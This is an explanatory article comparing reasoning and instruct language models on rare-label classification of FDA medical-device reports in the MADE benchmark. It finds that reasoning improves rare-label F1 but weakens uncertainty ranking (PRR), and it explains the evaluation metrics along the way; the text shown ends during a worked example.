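# Reasoning models on rare labels: better accuracy, weaker uncertainty estimates

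## Rare labels, reasoning models and what makes an uncertainty estimate good

Text classification means giving a document one or more labels from a fixed list. Regulators, hospitals and statistical agencies depend on it to turn written reports of incidents, such as a fall, a burn or a faulty pump, into codes they can count. Software now does much of this coding. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can do it from written instructions and a handful of examples. For this to be safe, the software has to label rare categories correctly, because the most serious events are often among the rarest, and it has to report lower confidence when its answer is likely to be wrong.

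Confidence matters because offices let the software assign the codes to which it gives the highest probability and have a person assign the rest. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does this with reports in its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. Its staff test thresholds between 0 and 100%. At each one, they use the software's code wherever its probability is above the threshold and a human's code everywhere else, then compare the combined set with a gold standard. They look for the threshold that gives the best overall quality, and they hold back a sample of cases to keep checking the arrangement. According to the Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025), software assigned 26% of occupation codes and none of the other codes in 2014. In 2023 it assigned between 72% and 89% of every kind of code.

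Acting on confident predictions and passing the rest to a person is called selective prediction. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) give each input x a confidence score g(x) and set a threshold τ. The system accepts a prediction when g(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and risk is the error rate among those. Raising τ lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if wrong predictions tend to score lower than correct ones. Even an accurate classifier can fail this condition, because its few errors may be spread evenly through its most confident predictions. In *MADE*, a benchmark of medical-device reports, Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) raised this concern about language models that reason at length before they answer.

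### Rare labels and macro F1

Incident labels tend to be long-tailed, meaning a few categories are very common and most are rare. Agarwal and colleagues sort labels into four bands by their frequency in the training data: head (above 1%), medium (0.1–1%), tail (0.01–0.1%) and extreme-tail (below 0.01%). In a training set of 300,000 reports, an extreme-tail label appears fewer than 30 times.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is almost useless for judging performance on rare labels. Suppose 990 of 1,000 reports describe a display fault and ten describe a battery fire. A classifier that always answers "display fault" is 99% accurate but never identifies a fire.

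The F1 score exposes the failure because it looks at one label at a time. For a label c, let TP be the number of reports that correctly receive the label, FP the number that receive it wrongly, and FN the number that should have received it and did not. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of the classifier's uses of the label that are right. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of true cases that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all C labels:

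$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F1_c$$

In the battery example, F1 is 0.995 for display faults and 0 for fires, so macro F1 is about 0.50, while accuracy is 0.99. The gap is smaller when no class is rare. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 cases in classes of 50, 30 and 20. The model classifies 80 cases correctly overall but only half of the smallest class, which gives an accuracy of 80% and a macro F1 of 75.7%.

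Papers use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas. One is the average of per-label F1 scores described above; the other first averages precision and recall over the labels and then takes the harmonic mean of those averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), the average of per-label scores is the common definition, but even this version does not treat all labels strictly alike, because precision depends on how common a label is. For example, if a classifier catches every fire and wrongly flags 1% of other reports, then with ten fires among 1,000 reports it raises about ten false alarms, and its precision is about 50%. With 500 fires, it raises five false alarms, and its precision is 99%. The classifier has the same skill in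 both cases, so a low F1 on a rare label partly reflects the label's rarity.

Micro F1 pools the counts of all labels before computing the score. When each document has exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy (*Metrics for Multi-Class Classification*, 2020), so it hides failure on rare labels as much as accuracy does.

### Reasoning models and instruct models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. An instruct model is a language model tuned to follow instructions, and it answers without a long preamble. A reasoning model has had further training that teaches it to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace. Papers also call reasoning models "thinking models"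 or "large reasoning models". *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the early examples o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Much of the training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and a right answer earns a reward. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, note that the need for checkable answers has in practice meant training mostly on mathematics. Coding injury reports is a different kind of task. A smaller model can also learn to reason by imitating a larger one. DeepSeek-R1-8B, one of the three models in their study, is an existing 8-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned on reasoning traces from the much larger DeepSeek R1.

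Comparing a reasoning model with an unrelated instruct model would mix up the effect of reasoning with the effects of size, training data and other differences. Welch and colleagues use two cleaner comparisons. The first keeps the model fixed by asking one instruct model to reason step by step in some runs (chain-of-thought prompting) and to answer directly in others. The second compares sibling models that share a base model, such as the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. The sibling comparison is closer to the choice a buyer faces, but any difference could come from the reasoning trace or from the thinking version's extra training.

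### Three sources of confidence

A language model's confidence in an answer can be measured in several ways. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning model's output as a trace r, an answer a and, if the prompt asks for it, a confidence c between 0 and 1. A score for the answer can come from the probabilities the model assigns to a, from c, or from running the model again and seeing whether a changes.

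| Signal | Basis | Access | Runs per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-token confidence | Probabilities of the tokens in the final answer | Token probabilities | One |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase in the model's own text | Text only | One |
| Agreement across samples | Final answers of repeated runs | Text only | Several, each with a full trace |

Answer-token confidence starts from the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its L tokens given the question x, the trace and the answer tokens so far:

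$$P(a \mid x, r) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(a_l \mid a_{<l}, x, r)$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, so researchers often take the L-th root, where L is the number of tokens, which brings the score back to 0.9. Perplexity is the inverse of that root. Entropy, another variant, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the tokens it could have written at each position. All of these measures need the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems withhold. Mei and colleagues found that closed reasoning models generally withheld them in 2025, and Agarwal and colleagues could get token probabilities from GPT-4.1 but not from GPT-5.

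Stated confidence (papers say "verbalized") requires much less. The prompt tells the model to add a figure to its answer, which any system that returns text can do. Del and colleagues, for instance, ask for a number out of 100 and divide it by 100. The weakness is that the figure is itself generated text, and its wording and scale depend on the prompt. A hybrid method shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Welch and colleagues call this self-reported confidence, but it requires token probabilities as well as a second query.

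Agreement across samples requires some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, since otherwise every run would come out much the same. The user runs the same input K times, takes the most common answer â, and computes the share of runs that gave it:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when run i gave the answer â and 0 otherwise. The score is also called "consistency" or "self-consistency". With K = 5 it can take only five values, so large groups of inputs are tied. For a reasoning model, it also takes more compute than the other options, because each run writes a complete trace that may be thousands of tokens long. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) states the assumption behind the score, which is that variation between runs reflects the model's uncertainty about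 the answer. A model that makes the same mistake in every run still gets a score of full agreement.

### Calibration and ranking quality

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It has high ranking quality if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the actual values. Calibration depends on the population being scored, so a score can be calibrated over all reports but badly calibrated on those with rare labels.

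Two imaginary classifiers, each right on 80% of reports, show that a classifier can do well on one of the two properties and badly on the other. The constant classifier always reports a confidence of 0.80. The overconfident classifier reports 0.99 when it is right and 0.91 when it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. It sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

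$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The constant classifier puts everything into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its ECE is 0, a perfect score. With ten bins of equal width, a usual choice, the overconfident classifier also has a single occupied bin, the one from 0.9 to 1.0. Average confidence there is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.974 and accuracy is 0.80, so the ECE is about 0.17. With narrower bins that separate 0.91 from 0.99, the same classifier's ECE would be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.19. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins. A more serious problem, which *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out, is that an estimator that always reports the base rate gets the same perfect ECE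 as an oracle that assigns 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence p̂ and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by reporting true probabilities. It would distinguish the oracle (0) from the constant classifier (0.16), but it combines calibration with separation, so one can hide the other. The overconfident classifier scores 0.166, only slightly worse than the constant one. *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions a decomposition that explains why the two scores are so close. The Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating outcomes (resolution), plus a term for how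 uncertain the outcomes were to begin with. The last term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both classifiers. The constant classifier has neither penalty nor credit. The overconfident classifier has a penalty of 0.166 and a credit of 0.160, which nearly cancel.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking and nothing else. It is the chance that a random right answer x⁺ has a higher score s than a random wrong answer x⁻, with ties counting as half:

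$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\bigl(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\bigr)$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares AUROC to a bet that, given a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet is won, with a tie counting as half a win. The constant classifier always ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. The overconfident classifier wins every time, so its AUROC is 1. Rescaling the scores doesn't change AUROC as long as their order stays the same.

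The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures ranking through the job that selective prediction has to do. Malinin and Gales give an early full account in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020). Hand predictions to a person one by one, least certain first, assume that the person always answers correctly, and plot the remaining error rate against the share handed over. With 20% errors, a random order gives a straight line from 0.20 down to 0, and the area under it is 0.10. A perfect order removes every error within the first 20% of cases and leaves an area of 0.02. PRR is the area that the actual order saves relative to random, as a share of what the perfect order saves:

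$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{random}} - \text{area}_{\text{actual}}}{\text{area}_{\text{random}} - \text{area}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

The overconfident classifier has a PRR of 1. The constant classifier orders reports arbitrarily, so its PRR is 0 on average. If the errors are spread evenly through the least certain 40% of reports, the area is 0.04 and PRR is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. A negative PRR means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

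When every answer is simply right or wrong, this version of PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so a PRR of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.6. The equality does not hold for other versions. Agarwal and colleagues discard the rejected predictions instead of correcting them, and grade the rest by how far the predicted set of labels overlaps the true set. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) counts only the first half of the curve, on the grounds that few users would reject more than half of a system's answers. PRR figures from different papers are therefore not exactly comparable. Within one paper, PRR hardly depends on accuracy, which matters a great deal for reasoning models. A measure such as the error rate among accepted answers can improve merely because the model gets more answers right, even if its confidence scores become worse at separating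 right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers disagree about which property should come first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret than calibration and less useful in deployment, since it ignores whether the scores match actual accuracy. Welch and colleagues prefer ranking measures because many useful scores are not probabilities. Ranking is more useful for the office with the incident reports. If its staff had a sample of reports with known answers, they would soon notice that the overconfident classifier is right when its confidence is 0.99 and wrong when it is 0.91. A threshold of 0.95 would then accept the 80% of reports that it codes correctly and send every error to a person. The constant classifier gives every report the same confidence, so any threshold would accept all of them or none. Calibration matters most when there is no such sample and someone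 has to take the scores at face value. An office that set its threshold at 0.90, expecting at most one error in ten, would accept every answer from the overconfident classifier, and one in five would be wrong.

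## A benchmark of medical-device reports that found both effects

MADE consists of real reports that manufacturers, hospitals, distributors, patients and physicians send to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious or undesirable events involving medical devices. According to the FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*, these devices range from bedpans and tongue depressors to programmable pacemakers and surgical lasers. The agency's public database holds the last ten years of reports and grows every month, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. It includes codes for what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient.

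Agarwal and colleagues turned 488,273 of these reports into a test of multi-label classification, in which one report can have several labels. The average report is about 370 tokens long and has 8.79 labels out of a possible 1,154. The labels come from an international terminology with three levels. Codes that start with A describe device problems, and codes that start with E describe effects on health. For example, A01 is a problem in the interaction between patient and device, and A0101 is an incompatibility between the two. A report with a specific code must also have the broader codes above it, so a report with A040507 also has A0405 and A04. A report with three unrelated problems at the most specific level therefore has nine labels.

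The training set has 298,825 reports from 2015 to 2023, and the validation set has 71,271 from the first half of 2024. The test set has 118,177 reports from July 2024 to June 2025, and the published scores come from 10,288 of them. Testing on later reports lowers the risk that the answers were in the web text used to train a model. This works for GPT-5, which has a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, because the FDA released the first test reports in October 2024 or later. Agarwal and colleagues found no official cutoff date for Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2, all released in 2025, so some exposure is possible. Any exposure would probably have helped both models in a sibling pair.

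### Four ways of using the models

The study compares two kinds of fine-tuning with two kinds of prompting. Discriminative fine-tuning trains a model to output a separate probability for each of the 1,154 labels. A label applies if its probability exceeds a threshold chosen for that label on the validation set. Generative fine-tuning trains a model to write the list of codes as text. Prompting uses a trained model without further training. Agarwal and colleagues prompted seven instruct models and eight reasoning models.

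The prompt contains the label definitions, the hierarchy rules and ten past reports with the codes people gave them. A nearest-neighbour search picks the ten reports most similar in content to the new one. The model must reply only with codes, one per line, though a reasoning model writes its trace first. The prompt therefore defines a rare label even if none of the ten examples has it, whereas a fine-tuned model has to learn an extreme-tail label from fewer than 30 training reports.

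Of the 1,154 labels, 144 are head labels, 481 medium, 348 tail and 181 extreme-tail. Besides macro F1 in each band, the study reports the Jaccard score, which is the number of labels in both the predicted and true sets divided by the number in either. If a model predicts A04, A0405, A040507 and E01, and the true labels are A04, A0405, E01 and E0101, the sets share three of five labels, so the score is 0.6. Unlike macro F1, the average Jaccard score gives every report the same weight, so rare labels hardly affect it.

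For the prompted models, uncertainty is computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the list of codes. Agarwal and colleagues tried five formulas, including entropy and perplexity, and their main results use the one that gave each model its best PRR. Their PRR ranks whole reports and grades them by Jaccard score. They also compute Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rankings, between uncertainty and correctness for each label, then average over the labels. A useful uncertainty score gives a clearly negative ρ, because correct answers should come with low uncertainty.

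### Reasoning and instruct versions of Qwen3

Three sibling pairs of Qwen3 models offer the cleanest comparison. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Measure | 235B Instruct | 235B Thinking | 30B Instruct | 30B Thinking | 4B Instruct | 4B Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macro F1, all labels | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Macro F1, head | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
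| Macro F1, medium | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Macro F1, tail | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Macro F1, extreme tail | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Jaccard score | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| PRR | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Spearman's ρ | −0.34 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.27 | −0.02 |

The thinking version has the higher macro F1 in every frequency band at every model size. In the 235B pair, F1 rises by only 0.02 on head labels but by 0.09 on extreme-tail labels, from 0.24 to 0.33. Tail and extreme-tail labels make up a little under half of the list and account for roughly three-fifths of the rise in overall macro F1. The Jaccard score falls from 0.49 to 0.48, so the thinking version is no better on a typical report. Its advantage is on labels that few reports have.

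The same pair's PRR falls from 0.56 to 0.34. A difference in overall quality can't explain the drop, because the two have almost the same Jaccard score. The thinking version makes about as many mistakes per report, but its uncertainty estimates are less useful for finding them.

The 30B pair shows both effects at their largest. From the instruct model to the thinking model, extreme-tail F1 rises from 0.05 to 0.28 and PRR falls from 0.54 to 0.08, so sending the thinking model's least certain reports to a person is barely better than sending a random selection. However, the 30B instruct model has a lower macro F1 than the 4B instruct model, 0.22 against 0.29, so part of the gain may be recovery from an unusually poor result. Spearman's ρ also doesn't worsen along with PRR in this pair. It is close to zero for both models and slightly better for the thinking one. The 30B instruct model may rank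 whole reports well but still be a poor guide to which individual labels are wrong. In the other two pairs, ρ moves towards zero along with PRR, which makes the 235B and 4B results more convincing than the 30B one.

The choice of formula doesn't explain the reasoning models' low scores. All five formulas give an average PRR between 0.17 and 0.19 for the reasoning models, compared with 0.37 to 0.45 for the instruct models. The weakness also isn't confined to Qwen3. The seven reasoning models with a score range from 0.05, for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, to 0.34, for Qwen3-235B Thinking. Five of the seven instruct models score between 0.45 and 0.60. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B at 0.20 and Kimi K2 at 0.28, had failed at the task itself, with macro F1 below 0.10.

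Some of these differences could be noise, because Agarwal and colleagues ran most models only once. They report two PRRs for some models, and the gaps suggest how large the noise is. Qwen3-235B Instruct has a PRR of 0.56 in the main results and 0.54 in a comparison of methods, while a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B has 0.60 in the main results and 0.70 in an appendix. PRR falls by 0.22, 0.46 and 0.28 within the three Qwen3 pairs, more than either of those gaps. I would trust the direction of the effect more than its exact size.

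Agarwal and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are unsuitable for deciding which cases to pass to an expert "without further calibration". Calibration in the usual sense only rescales the scores, which leaves PRR unchanged, so a remedy would need other information about which answers are wrong. The study lists the cause of the weak ranking as a question for future research.

### GPT-5 and the fine-tuned models

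GPT-5 had the study's highest F1 on extreme-tail labels, 0.34, just ahead of Qwen3-235B Thinking. Across all labels, it tied with a fine-tuned model of only 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Use | Macro F1, all labels | Head | Extreme tail | Jaccard | PRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Prompted, reasoning | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.57 | Not available |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted, instruct | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
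| Llama-3.1-8B | Discriminative fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Generative fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Generative fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The fine-tuned Llama and GPT-5 tie at 0.54, but the Llama is better on head labels, where it had thousands of training examples, and GPT-5 scores almost three times as high on the extreme tail. No fine-tuned model in the main comparison scores above 0.16 there. Reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a high score on rare labels, though. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scores 0.15, behind the non-reasoning models GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B Instruct.

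GPT-5 has no PRR because its API did not supply token probabilities. The study therefore provides no evidence about the uncertainty estimates of its most accurate reasoning model, and its evidence for weak ranking comes entirely from open-weight models. GPT-4.1 has a PRR of 0.45, but this can't substitute for GPT-5's missing figure because the two models are not as closely related as the Qwen3 models are to each other.

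Llama-3.1-8B had the best PRR in the main results, 0.63, after generative fine-tuning. Training the same base model discriminatively gave a higher macro F1 but a PRR of only 0.47. An office that chose the generative version to get the most reliable referrals to human coders would miss most of the rarest problems. No model combined strong performance on the extreme tail with a good ranking of its own errors.

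### A calibration score that misses overconfidence

By one of Agarwal and colleagues' measures, positive-class expected calibration error (ECE₊), reasoning appears to improve the confidence scores. Unlike ordinary ECE, ECE₊ uses only the reports that truly have the label in question.

For a label c, take the N reports that have it and sort them into bins by the model's confidence p in that label. Ordinary ECE would compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its reports that have the label. Here that share is 1 in every bin, because every report without the label is gone. The bins then drop out of the formula:

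$$\mathrm{ECE}_{+,c} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

The score for a label is one minus the average confidence on its true cases, and the overall score is the average over labels, so lower is better. Qwen3-235B Thinking has the best score of any model, 0.45, compared with 0.56 for the instruct version. The thinking version also scores better in the two pairs of smaller models. Reasoning models have a median score of 0.59, close to the 0.57 for generative fine-tuning and well below the 0.68 for prompted instruct models.

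These numbers are poor evidence of calibration. A model that assigned all 1,154 labels to every report with complete certainty would get a perfect 0, even though almost all of those labels would be wrong. For each label, the score leaves out the reports on which that label is wrong, so it can't detect overconfidence.

ECE₊ can't establish underconfidence either. If 100 reports are too vague to show whether a label applies, and it applies to 50 of them, a model that gives the label a confidence of 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated. Its ordinary ECE is 0, but its ECE₊ is 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues interpret even their best score of 0.45 as a sign of substantial underconfidence, but a well-calibrated model working from ambiguous reports could get the same score.

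For models that write a list of codes, ECE₊ probably also reflects how many true labels they find. A label missing from the list has no tokens from which to compute a confidence. If that confidence is counted as zero, every missed label raises ECE₊. Kimi K2's ECE₊ of 0.97 is consistent with this, since it found very few true labels. In the 235B pair, reasoning improves extreme-tail ECE₊ from 0.75 to 0.63, but this may reflect the same improvement already measured by F1.

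*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that counts both kinds of mistake. For each label, it splits the predictions into those that assign the label (confidence of at least 0.5) and those that do not. It then divides each group into bins with roughly equal numbers of predictions and takes the unweighted average of the gaps. The two groups get equal weight, however rare the label is.

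A made-up case shows how much the choice of measure matters. Among 10,000 reports, a model gives the label "battery fire" a confidence of 0.95 on ten and almost 0 on the rest. Only two of the 10,000 reports describe battery fires, and both are among the ten. The gap between the model's confidence and the share of fires among the ten is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

| Measure | Result | What determines it |
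| --- | --- | --- |
| ECE₊ | 0.05 | Only the two real fires count |
| Ordinary ECE for the label | About 0.001 | The ten reports are 0.1% of the total |
| Henning and colleagues' measure | About 0.38 | The ten reports get half the weight |

Eight out of ten fire alerts are false, but only the last measure shows a serious problem. Henning and colleagues tested that measure on news articles with 103 topics and hospital notes with 8,930 medical codes. Prompted language models were less well calibrated on this data than fine-tuned classifiers, even when the prompt included retrieved examples, as MADE's prompts do. Applying the measure to MADE's prompted models would take extra work, because it requires a confidence for every label, including those the model rejects. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a language model would have to go through all the labels that do not apply to produce these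 figures, which would be impractical.

### Signals that the study did not try on reasoning models

All the PRR figures for reasoning models use answer-token confidence. The study tested stated confidence and agreement across samples on only two models, Llama-3.1-70B Instruct and Qwen3-235B Instruct.

To measure agreement, Agarwal and colleagues ran each input five times and computed the Jaccard score between every pair of answers. They used the eigenvalues of a matrix to combine these scores into one number, which behaves roughly like a count of different answers. It is 1 when all five lists are identical and 5 when no two share a label. This suits label lists better than counting exact matches, since two lists of nine codes may differ in only one.

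| Signal | PRR, Llama-3.1-70B Instruct | PRR, Qwen3-235B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of answer tokens | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Entropy combined with agreement | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Agreement across runs did nearly as well as token entropy on these instruct models but required five times as many runs. This doesn't tell us whether it would also do well on a reasoning model. Each new run of a reasoning model produces a new trace and may reach a different list of codes, and the token probabilities of a single run can't show that variation. The low PRR of reasoning models is therefore a result about one signal, and the models may still contain usable information about their own errors.

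Stated confidence was useless for ranking in both models. Each model had to give its codes and a confidence number for each one in a single reply. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a second prompt, asking about an answer already given, might have worked better, but they did not test one.

### Does the weak ranking extend to rare labels?

The study found better performance on rare labels and weaker uncertainty estimates in the same models. It did not show that the uncertainty estimates are weak on the rare labels themselves. Agarwal and colleagues broke down F1 and ECE₊ by label frequency, but not PRR. PRR ranks whole reports, and most labels in a report are likely to be common ones, partly because assigning a specific code also assigns its broader codes. A model could have a low PRR because it ranks reports poorly by their errors on common codes, yet still be less certain about a rare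 code that it gets wrong. The reverse is also possible.

Spearman's ρ averages over labels, so rare ones have much more influence on it. Its move from −0.34 to −0.09 in the 235B pair suggests that the problem is not limited to a few common codes, but we would need a breakdown by band to conclude more.

Even the F1 scores on extreme-tail labels are based on very few cases. If such a label is as rare in the 10,288 scored reports as in the training set, it should appear about once or less. When a label has one true case, its F1 is 0 if the model misses that case, 1 if the model finds it, and 0.67 if the model finds it but also raises one false alarm. Averaging over 181 labels makes the result more stable, but the 235B pair's gain of 0.09 is still equivalent to about 16 labels going from 0 to 1. The gain is credible because it recurs at all three model sizes, although the three comparisons use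 the same reports and so are not independent.

If a label has no test cases and the model never assigns it, its F1 is zero divided by zero, and the average depends on what value that F1 is given by convention. Henning and colleagues handle this in their hospital data by averaging only over labels that occur in the evaluation set.

### How reliable are the human codes?

An answer in MADE counts as right if it matches the code in the FDA's records. Each report appears to have had only one annotator, so nobody knows how often two trained people would agree. Some of the codes come from manufacturers, who may have an interest in how an incident is described, and the FDA does not extensively verify the reports.

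Muaz, Janjua and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for LLM-Guided and ISO 5338-Aligned Data Engineering*, give some idea of how large the problem might be. They drew 10,000 reports from the same FDA database, of which 2,899 remained after cleaning. They had Google's Gemini Flash 3 code each report without access to the human codes, and kept only those where the model's code and the human's matched at the middle level of the hierarchy. This removed 40% of the records for device problems and 58% for health effects.

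Muaz and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the reports' wording and a smaller share to human coding errors. Manufacturers' regulatory staff write cautiously to avoid admitting liability, which leaves even an expert unsure which code applies. Gemini's own mistakes must also account for some of the disagreement. The study's design can't separate these three causes, so the removal rates are not estimates of how many human codes are wrong.

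Muaz and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the remaining, supposedly clearer reports, on which a person and another model had broadly agreed. Without examples, it matched at least one human code exactly on 36% of device-problem records and 23% of health-effect records. For the broadest codes, the figures were 59% and 69%, so much of the difficulty came from choosing the specific code.

Unreliable codes limit any model's score on MADE. They can also lower PRR, because a model that is confident and correct is scored as confidently wrong when the record has an error. They are less likely to explain the difference within a Qwen3 pair, since both models are tested on the same records. They also make it hard to say how far a better model could raise the best macro F1 above 0.54.

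### Later results on the benchmark

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026) tested a newer kind of system, Jev, on the same 10,288 reports. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is a "typed decision model" that takes a question with a fixed set of possible answers and returns a probability for each one, with no training on the task. For MADE, Šuppa and Kopčan asked Jev yes-or-no questions about the codes, starting with the broadest and working down the hierarchy.

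Jev reached a macro F1 of 32.9 out of 100. In the original study, the best fine-tuned model reached 54.0 and a prompted language model reached 43.0. The comparison with the prompted model is not quite even, because its prompts included ten similar reports with their codes and Jev was given none. Jev also scored below the published method on each of the other four test sets with more than 300 possible labels. Choosing from a long list of specialised codes still seems hard for a model given only their names and definitions.

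Because Jev outputs probabilities, Šuppa and Kopčan could test it on selective prediction, letting it answer only when its confidence passed a threshold. They used 13 test sets scored by accuracy or by the top-ranked answer, which did not include MADE, a benchmark scored by macro F1. Their MADE result therefore covers only accuracy, and the benchmark's PRR figures for reasoning models are still for models released in 2025.

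## How reasoning can help a model recognise rare labels

In MADE, a fine-tuned classifier has to learn a rare label from past reports, while a prompted model can read the label's definition. A reasoning model can also compare definitions and reread the report before it writes a code. The benchmark's F1 scores do not show which of these abilities explains the better performance on rare labels.

### Learning a label from fewer than 30 reports

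The discriminative classifiers that Agarwal and colleagues trained get no definitions, so they learn about a label only from the training reports. For each report with a given extreme-tail label, there are about 10,000 or more without it. Training uses batches of 512 reports, and roughly 19 in 20 batches contain no example of the label and push its probability towards zero.

The label's probability threshold is another weak point, because it is chosen on a validation set that should contain an extreme-tail label about seven times at most. The generative models also have too few examples, and their 512-token input is too short to hold 1,154 definitions.

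Training that emphasises rare labels can help a model recognise them. *When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* (2025) compared small fine-tuned models with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at assigning codes from a fixed scheme. Giving rare codes more weight in training and sampling them more often raised the fine-tuned models' agreement with human coders on three rare codes from near zero to between 0.18 and 0.36 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The prompted GPT-4o models remained weak on rare codes. Agarwal and colleagues tried an ordinary training objective and a hierarchical one, so their typical extreme-tail F1 of 0.12 may understate what fine-tuning can do.

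### One report, three kinds of model

Take an invented report: "The infusion pump shut down with a loud pop. A technician found soot and a small pit on one charging contact. There was no flame and the patient was unharmed." Suppose the correct label is "electrical arcing", defined as current jumping across a gap between conductors, and 20 training reports have this label.

The fine-tuned classifier has to recognise the case from those 20 reports. If most of them contain the word "arc" or "spark" and this report doesn't, it will look more like the thousands about sudden shutdowns, and the classifier will give the rare label a low probability.

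An instruct model has the definition in its prompt and may have learned from its general training that arcing leaves pits in metal, so it could well make the match. But because it must reply only with codes, it has to choose among 1,154 definitions as it writes the list.

A reasoning model can do some of the work in its trace:

1. It lists the evidence: a pop, a shutdown, soot and a pitted contact, but no flame and no injury.
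2. It goes down the hierarchy. The problem is electrical, not mechanical or a software fault, which leaves perhaps a dozen labels.
3. It compares the closest definitions. "Overheating" requires a sign of high temperature, and "short circuit" a path that current should not take. "Arcing" explains the pit.
4. It checks the remaining candidates against the report and drops "fire" and "burn".
5. It writes the code for arcing together with the broader codes above it.

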